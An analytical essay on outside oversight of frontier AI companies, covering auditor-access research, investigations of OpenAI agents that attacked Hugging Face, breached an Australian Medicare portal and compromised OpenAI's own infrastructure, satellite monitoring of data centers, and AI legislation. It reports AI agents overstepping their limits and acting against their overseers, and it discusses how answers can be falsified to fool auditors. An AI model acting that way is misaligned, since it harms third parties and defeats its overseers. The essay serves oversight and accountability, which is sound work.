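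The companies think they are moving in this direction. METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successors without people, but might be able to "in the near future". If AI took over enough of the work that researchers did only 20 percent of it instead of 80, the formula above implies that the same walkout by a quarter of them would reduce the company's progress by 2.5 percent instead of 10, even if the company were no better at replacing them.

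This calculation assumes that the work still done by humans is like the rest. If the people who stay are the ones who decide what to train and check whether the results can be trusted, a handful of refusals could stop the company's work. For a while, automation could give these employees more leverage while most others lose theirs. But they might not use it for oversight, since they would be among the company's best-paid and most trusted people.

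Employees who want outside evaluators to have a legal right of access therefore have a reason to press for it soon, while their company still needs their labor.

### Threats and violence

A few people have gone beyond withholding cooperation. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in their offices because of a threat it linked to a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group, which says it is committed to non-violence, had already broken with him. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center. The shooter left a note that read "No data centers". A few days later, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

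Research on other movements suggests that violence usually reduces support for them, though not all studies agree. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black protest in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties. Using rainfall much as Madestam and colleagues did, he estimated that the violent protests after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, which was probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

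Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found a different effect in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*. After the 1992 Los Angeles riot, people who lived nearby became more willing to vote for spending on public schools. According to Commons Library's summary of Chenoweth's later work, organised armed violence seems to reduce a peaceful movement's chances, while the effects of unarmed violence by crowds are less clear.

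All of this research concerns crowds or armed groups, so it may not apply to a single attacker whom the campaign groups disown. An experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group's extreme tactics can even make people more sympathetic to a moderate group with the same aims, apparently because the moderates look reasonable by comparison. This effect depends on the public being able to tell the two groups apart. Few people could name any organisation that campaigns on AI, and many might not distinguish someone who wants to pause AI from someone who throws a firebomb for the same reason.

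## What auditors can find without inside access

Unlike a boycott, an audit can't succeed if the people involved know very little about the company, because testers can judge only what they can see. Researchers had argued for years about how much testers miss without inside access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured whether more queries and computing power could make up for the lack of access.

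### How the experiment works

The auditor in these experiments is itself a small neural network, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe. They showed each probe examples for which they already knew the right answer, let it learn from them, and then scored it on new examples. They repeated this with different amounts of three resources:

- access, meaning how much of the audited model the probe could see
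- data, meaning how many of the model's responses the probe had to work with
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe

A neural network processes a question in layers, each passing numbers to the next. A probe with the least access used only the question and the model's final answer. With more access, it also used the numerical score behind the answer, and then the numbers from the layers in between, starting with the layer closest to the answer.

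Queries can replace access if a probe with many queries and little access scores as well as one with few queries and a lot of access. Goyal and colleagues call this an exchange rate and think auditors could use it in negotiations. If a company refused to open a model's internals, the auditor could ask for more queries instead, provided the exchange rate for that task made this worthwhile.

Two of the three tasks use a measure called AUROC, which is how often the probe gives a randomly picked lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

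### Measuring unfairness

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two categories), deliberately making some fairer than others. Each probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. If a lender's software approved 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other, the gap would be 0.15.

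Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, which anyone can collect.

An auditor without a probe could simply count. If yes and no are about equally likely and the n queries are split evenly between the groups, the typical error is about

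$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 queries, the sampling error is 0.10, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.15 with any confidence. With 10,000 queries, it is 0.01. A few hundred volunteers could collect 10,000 answers in an afternoon without the company's help.

### Detecting falsified answers

In the second task, the auditor asks how a classifier treats one case, and the company cheats by sending back the classifier's response to a different case. A lender that wanted to hide discrimination might do this. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar case on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

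Probes that saw only the final predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. A "yes" looks the same for every applicant, so an auditor who sees nothing else would already have to know what the classifier should have said. Giving probes the score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The layer closest to the answer added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the question, which probably keeps more information about the original case, added 0.05.

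Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69 with full access. That average includes probes that learned from a single query per classifier. Probes that learned from more queries did better, though queries beyond about 100 per classifier made little difference.

A crowd may have an advantage that the experiment didn't test, because the probe judged each answer by itself. A company that falsifies answers only for auditors first has to recognise the auditors. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions until the tests ended. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volunteers with ordinary accounts could likewise ask a developer's chatbot the questions an official auditor had asked, and compare the replies with the auditor's. Chatbots vary their answers, so each question would have to be repeated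 many times, but a crowd could share that work. The method would fail if the company falsified everyone's answers or if the audited model wasn't on sale.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four real language models that anyone can download, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

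| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |
| Full access and the most data, tested on unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. The first layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company worried about trade secrets could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing a single layer.

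When lies are rare, a detector that scores 0.98 can be much more useful than one that scores 0.90. A detector that scores 0.90 might catch 90 percent of lies and wrongly flag 10 percent of honest replies. If 100 replies in 10,000 are lies, it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies. Someone has to check all 1,080 by hand, and only one in 12 is a lie. A detector that catches 98 percent of lies and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest replies would flag 98 lies and 198 honest replies, so about one flagged reply in three is a lie.

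The results also varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Mistral's was the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that sets the right amount of access for one model might therefore be wrong for another.

Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. In one set, models denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had said they meant harm. In another, models described themselves in the opposite way from usual. In a third, models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one. The probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than guessing on this third set, even with full access. Training on more of the familiar lies made the probes slightly worse on the new ones, probably because the probes had learned quirks specific to lying on instruction.

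Expert evaluators have this problem too. They most want to catch a model that lies for its own reasons, but they have few confirmed examples to train a detector on.

Other research is mixed on how much inside access helps. Goyal and colleagues cite a contest in which auditors tried to find a specially trained model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's internal values and training data succeeded, but a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used internal values did only slightly better than those that didn't.

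### How far the results apply to a crowd

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input. The third used larger language models, but none was a frontier model of 2026, and all the lies came from a benchmark. The charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen using the same test data used to score them. A real auditor gets one attempt and doesn't know the right answers. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

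The finding that larger probes helped little with lies also doesn't show whether overseers can manage without much computing power. Even the largest probe in the study had only 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Testing AI agents on tasks that take days takes far more computing power.

With those cautions, the study supports part of the case for distributed auditing. Volunteers can supply as many queries as anyone wants, and for a bias that shows up in the answers, this can replace inside access almost completely. But volunteers can't provide access to the model's internal layers, so if a company replaces every answer before sending it, more volunteers will only collect more of the replacements.

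Lie detection falls between the two, but a crowd would find it harder than the 0.90 suggests. The probe learned from transcripts in which the lies were already labelled, whereas a user who gets a false answer can't tell whether the model was lying or mistaken. Volunteers could ask the same question many times in neutral words to see whether the model usually gets it right, but that would take much more organisation than collecting screenshots.

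### Six days at OpenAI

All three tasks also require that the auditor can at least send the model a question. But most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an internal model that no customer had ever used.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how long it took to identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but the records that explained why were on OpenAI's computers.

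OpenAI then let three outsiders examine some of those records. The terms, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out in detail, were roughly these:

- Two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two and invited them back twice.
- They investigated seven agreed questions, such as what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed.
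- They could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
- OpenAI didn't pay them. It did give them free use of one of its models for the analysis, and they used about $400,000 worth.

The auditors received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

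Three people could not have read the material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged five million, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 40,000 working days to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, and warn that the agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

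This is one task done in private that a crowd could help with. If OpenAI published the transcripts, thousands of people could search them and compare notes. But the transcripts contain working attack methods and OpenAI's trade secrets, which someone with inside access would have to remove first. Sharing the transcripts with a smaller group of vetted outside researchers would be more realistic.

The investigators thought the exercise had set an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations, and praised OpenAI, which could have kept all outsiders out, for bringing them in early. An OpenAI spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

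Others thought the terms were much too narrow. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, whose own chief scientist took part in the investigation. The Indian Express quotes him as saying it covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

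METR wants a full investigation to go much further than OpenAI allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, which it expects to take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days they had, and that they understood some major parts of it only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have a much poorer account of the incident.

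The critics seem right about the scope, because it excludes the questions that would show whether something similar is likely to happen again. The precedent's value also depends on later assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when OpenAI let in more evaluators in November, it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Contracts can also limit what evaluators tell the public. The Indian Express reports that Reuters saw one that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

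### Who knew about the Medicare breach

Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, but when an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website, nobody outside OpenAI noticed for almost three months. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. The site, run by the agency Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system.

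Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct most of what followed. A minister released the documents to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. *Culmea ironiei*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays Guardian Australia and adds a meeting between Sam Altman and Australia's deputy prime minister. The public announcement is in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

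| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
| 1 September | Altman meets the deputy prime minister, and the breach doesn't come up | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | OpenAI, as the email goes unread |
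| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's security staff |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | The country's digital intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells the prime minister's office | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
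| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

The public therefore learned of the breach after 97 days. For up to 54 of them, apparently nobody knew. For at least 29, OpenAI knew and Australia didn't. The other 14 passed inside the Australian government, which took nine days to get the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office and its own AI specialists. (Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* starts its count on 18 June, the date of the breach in American time.)

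On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six reports. None covered the Medicare breach, though the company had known about it for over a month. Tom's Hardware suggests this was because the framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a slower track.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

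Anyone could have visited the portal that summer without seeing anything wrong. The agency had server logs but no reason to look for a problem until OpenAI emailed. Its staff then confirmed the weakness within five days. Once a developer discloses an incident, outsiders with modest resources may be able to check its account and fix the damage.

Parliament and journalists then established what the government had known and when, almost to the minute. They couldn't do the same for OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, for example, rests on its own account, because nobody outside the company has its internal messages.

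An outside group could not easily have found such breaches in OpenAI's records either, even with permission to search them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, roughly twice AISI's annual budget.

### What outsiders can learn from buildings and electricity

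AI developers can't hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, even if they keep their models and records private. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates of the size and construction schedule of the largest AI data centers. It bases these estimates on satellite images, building and environmental permits, and company announcements.

Cooling equipment is particularly useful evidence because nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. The number and type of cooling units outside the building therefore indicate how much power it can use. If an image shows 200 units that can each remove two megawatts of heat, the site can run at about 400 megawatts. If each AI chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of everything else in the building, that is enough power for about 200,000 chips.

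An analyst can then estimate what those chips could train. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work, 200,000 of them would do about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the analyst could establish, without the company's help, that the site could train a model covered by the law.

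A satellite image of a data center can't show whether the company is training a model there, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions. A company can also split training across several sites or rent chips from someone else. Nor can an image show whether Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, as it said it would, or what any model learned.

Physical evidence can contradict what officials and companies say. In 2025, residents of Memphis were worried about pollution from the gas turbines that powered xAI's data center. The mayor said only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents community groups, had the site photographed from the air with a thermal camera and counted 33 turbines giving off heat. The survey required an aircraft, a camera and people who knew what to look for, and it cost far less than evaluating a frontier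 model.

Arms control has relied on similar evidence for decades, and its theorists also considered how to detect what satellites can't see. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, argued in the early 1990s that ordinary citizens should help enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. The idea went back to American disarmament studies of the 1950s. Every country that signed the treaty would have to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, and to protect those who did.

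Rotblat's proposal depends on how many people a secret project needs. If a hidden weapons programme employs 500 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 99 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is optimistic, since a government that frightens one into silence will probably frighten the others too. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

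Citizen reporting on AI would rely on different people from those who test chatbots. An electrician might notice that a data center is larger than its permit allows, or an engineer might notice that a training run has started earlier than the company promised. They don't need to understand the whole project, because an inspector can follow up on their reports. There may be fewer such witnesses in future if AI takes over more of the developers' work.

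Citizen reporting also works only when somebody has noticed a problem. By OpenAI's account, its staff didn't know about the Medicare breach until August, so they could not have told Australia about it in June.

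## Whether public pressure can obtain the access and funds it cannot replace

Voters and campaigners who could never have found the Medicare breach themselves might still persuade a legislature to give inspectors the right and the money to search OpenAI's computers. Similarly, Americans who demonstrated against pollution in 1970 didn't need to know how to measure carbon monoxide.

### Earth Day and the agency that followed

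On 22 April 1970, about 20 million Americans, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day. Senator Gaylord Nelson had proposed it as a nationwide teach-in, and much of it happened at schools and colleges. By the end of the year, the federal government had created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and enacted a far stricter Clean Air Act.

Some of this would have happened without Earth Day. President Richard Nixon had signed a law on 1 January that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, and in February he sent Congress a 37-point programme against pollution. A council under the businessman Roy Ash was already studying how to merge the government's scattered environmental offices. It recommended a single agency only a week after Earth Day, so the demonstrations probably didn't inspire the idea.

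The demonstrations seem to have mattered more for the Clean Air Act. Nixon expected he might face Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution, in the 1972 election. In May 1970, *Vanishing Air*, by a research team working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, accused Muskie of being too easy on polluters. Muskie responded with a bill that required a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, although car makers protested that they didn't know how to do it. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 0, and Nixon signed the final act on 31 December.

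The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian call this a politicians' dilemma in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). Neither man could let the other look more committed to clean air, so each offered more than he would have chosen alone. On this account, public pressure is most useful when two rivals both think they can win the public's votes. Environmental groups were still small and poor in 1970 and could hardly have outspent the car industry.

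Some of Earth Day's effects took longer to appear. Hungerman and Moorthy, in *Every Day Is Earth Day* (2023), used the weather much as the study of the Tea Party rallies did. In places where the weather was unusually bad on 22 April 1970, support for environmental protection was weaker 10 to 20 years later, especially among people who were of school age in 1970.

The EPA had authority, access and capacity almost from the start. It opened in December 1970 with staff whom Nixon had transferred from existing offices, so it didn't have to build expertise from nothing. By the agency's own figures, it had 5,744 employees and a budget of about $1.3 billion in its first fiscal year, though most of the money went on grants for sewage works. A year later it had 8,358 employees. The Clean Air Act let its inspectors enter factories, examine records and take samples, and courts could fine a company that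 knowingly broke the rules up to $25,000 a day. Citizens could sue polluters, or the EPA itself if it failed to do something the act required.

### What happens when attention fades

Even at the time, the economist Anthony Downs expected the public to lose interest. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts worry about it, but few other people notice.
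2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or turn to another issue.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created in the second stage still exist.

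Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people suffered little from the problem, powerful groups or the majority benefited from its causes, and it wasn't exciting enough to hold attention. He expected interest in pollution to decline more slowly than usual because people could see and smell it.

Legislators pass laws during the second stage, and agencies enforce them during the later ones. Carmakers had until 1975 to meet the standards for two of the three main pollutants. The EPA granted a one-year extension in 1973, and Congress postponed the standards again in 1974 and 1977, after fuel prices had become a bigger worry. New cars did not meet the original limits on those two pollutants until 1980 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the EPA's staff from about 13,000 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983. But journalists and environmental groups had an existing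 agency to defend, and it survived. Its head resigned in 1983 amid a scandal over toxic waste, and staff numbers recovered.

Frontier AI fits Downs's conditions better than pollution did, because hardly anyone can see what a model does during training and many people like using chatbots. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face may keep renewing public interest, but nobody can schedule legislation around them.

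The leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and its timetable would leave plenty of time for people to lose interest. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and developers would have a year to undergo their first compliance audit. The largest developers would have to hire a verification firm within a year of the first such firm being licensed. If the first licence took nine months, that deadline would fall 21 months after enactment. If public attention halved every six months, half of it would remain when officials finished the rules, a quarter at the first audits and about 9 percent at the last deadline.

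### What AI laws give overseers

AI laws so far give overseers much less than the Clean Air Act gave the EPA.

| Measure | Power over developers | Inside information | Money for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Published safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but no inspections | No dedicated budget |
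| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office, paid for by developers |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Officials can demand documents and test the model, with access to source code if needed | The European Commission's budget |
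| White House accord, September 2026 | None, because it is voluntary | An external auditor | None announced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not passed | Fines of up to $1 million a day and orders to suspend a model | Outside firms can see records, staff and systems | Fees that cover the cost of registration |

The European law comes closest to what the EPA had. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives it access to skills it lacks. It may need these experts often, since its AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on other things, such as promoting European AI.

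Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the "closely related" state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to override. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. The original version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules of conduct and a way for people to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require developers to give auditors access.

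### The FRONTIER Act's audits, funding and preemption

The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to give outside auditors access. A company would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to hire an outside firm every year to check whether it followed its own safety plan. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and examine the company's internal use of models as well as its products. None of the four groups now at OpenAI has such a broad assignment.

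If a verifier decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that ignored the order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke it could go to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds, so this power would have little effect under a secretary who didn't want to use it.

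Developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers. The bill would forbid developers to link payment to the results, and verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the industry to keep their licences. These rules would prevent the most obvious abuses, but verifiers would depend on developers for future contracts. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

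Members of the public could send the government confidential reports of serious incidents. Officials would have to review each report from a developer, but the bill specifies only that they "may" review reports from the public. An agency short of staff would probably neglect the public's reports first.

The FRONTIER Act would give its new powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office might well be short of staff. The bill appropriates nothing for that office, and its only funding provision is a fee that covers the cost of keeping a register of developers. In June, the bill's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a much longer draft that combined audits with money for CAISI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). They later split the draft into 11 bills because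 as one bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The money for CAISI is now in a separate House bill.

A broader fee could fund a serious agency without hurting the companies much. One hundred research scientists at CAISI's higher planned salary would cost about $17 million a year. If ten companies qualified as large developers and split the bill equally, each would pay $1.7 million, or about half a percent of the minimum such a company spends on AI in a year. Equipment and computing power would add to the cost. The idea is not radical, since New York already charges developers for its office.

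Preemption is the most disputed part of the bill. The June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Preemption in the July text covers only disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but it has no expiry date. It would also take effect before developers had to follow most of the federal rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional statements.

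Trahan's rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, would replace this ceiling on state laws with a minimum standard that states could exceed. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". If the courts decided, a developer could challenge each new state law and delay it for years.

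Congress has left room for a stricter state before. In 1967, it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which already had some. Other states later gained the right to copy California's rules, and car makers then had to meet them in much of the country.

### What produced these measures

SB 53 came out of a failed campaign for a stronger law. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Actors, unions and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had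 written SB 1047, included much of this in SB 53.

A summer 2025 version of the bill would still have required outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in early September. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it that month. Campaigners had kept attention on the issue after the veto, and the academics gave Newsom a reason to sign something. But the law contains mainly what companies could accept, since several of them already published safety plans. It doesn't give outsiders the access that campaigners had wanted.

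New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also weakened her state's law before signing it in December 2025. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which she negotiated down to $1 million and $3 million. But she added the new office, which may be more useful than larger fines if its staff can spot violations.

The changes to the FRONTIER Act are easier to trace to outside pressure. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year preemption of state laws. According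 to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of such comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted changes, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

The attack on Hugging Face probably had little effect on the July text. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only two days before the bill was introduced, when the sponsors had already been revising it for weeks. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, did cite the escape of OpenAI's agents as a reason to pass the bill, in a statement published by Representative Lori Trahan's office. The incident may have had more effect on the companies' attitudes. By September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had told an audience that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party audits,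 Saxena reports.

Trahan proposed the floor two weeks after Democrats won both houses. The June campaign had narrowed preemption, and the election probably did more to change the kind of preemption Democrats would accept. Neither the campaign nor the election produced money for the under secretary. As one would expect from Downs's account, advertisements and letters about state laws are easy to write, but few people campaign over an appropriation.

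The federal government can also support the companies' position against a state bill. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so voters at least didn't punish him for the bill, though their vote came too late to save it. He plans to bring it back.

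### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had more success when they worked through officials who already had the power to block a company's plans. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and that the charity that controlled OpenAI would get shares but give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, can go to court to stop a charity from misusing its assets.

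EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian charities and community groups, pressed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. It argued that the assets of OpenAI's charity belonged to the public and should go to an independent body. Former employees and prominent academics separately asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in charge, and Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion.

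OpenAI also had to complete its restructuring by the end of 2025, or a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion. An attorney general could therefore have cost the company a great deal just by threatening a long lawsuit. In May 2025, after talks with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI said the charity would keep control. The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October.

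OpenAI made several concessions. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop a model's release. The directors must put the charity's mission ahead of shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security. Both attorneys general can keep monitoring these commitments.

The coalition's campaign preserved the foundation's authority over OpenAI but did not make the foundation independent. The foundation and the company have mostly the same directors, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company also run it. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits, above which all further gains would have gone to the foundation, and the foundation ended up with about a quarter of the shares. No outside evaluator gained a right to inspect anything.

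It's hard to say how much of this the coalition achieved, since the former employees, Musk and the attorneys general's own lawyers were all pressing for similar outcomes. The coalition, which most Californians probably never heard of, relied on organised groups with a good legal argument.

### Why Britain has an institute but no law

In a survey published in December 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, 89 percent of people in Britain supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the July 2024 election, and the King's Speech that month repeated the plan. But the government has still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

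Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's AISI in 2023 mostly because experts and officials were worried, without a mass public campaign like Earth Day. But AISI still has no legal right to inspect models. California, by contrast, imposes legal duties on developers but has hardly any inspectors. If the scarcest input limits oversight, another £120 million for AISI would improve British oversight less than a short law on access would, at least until AISI has seen everything the companies are willing to show it.

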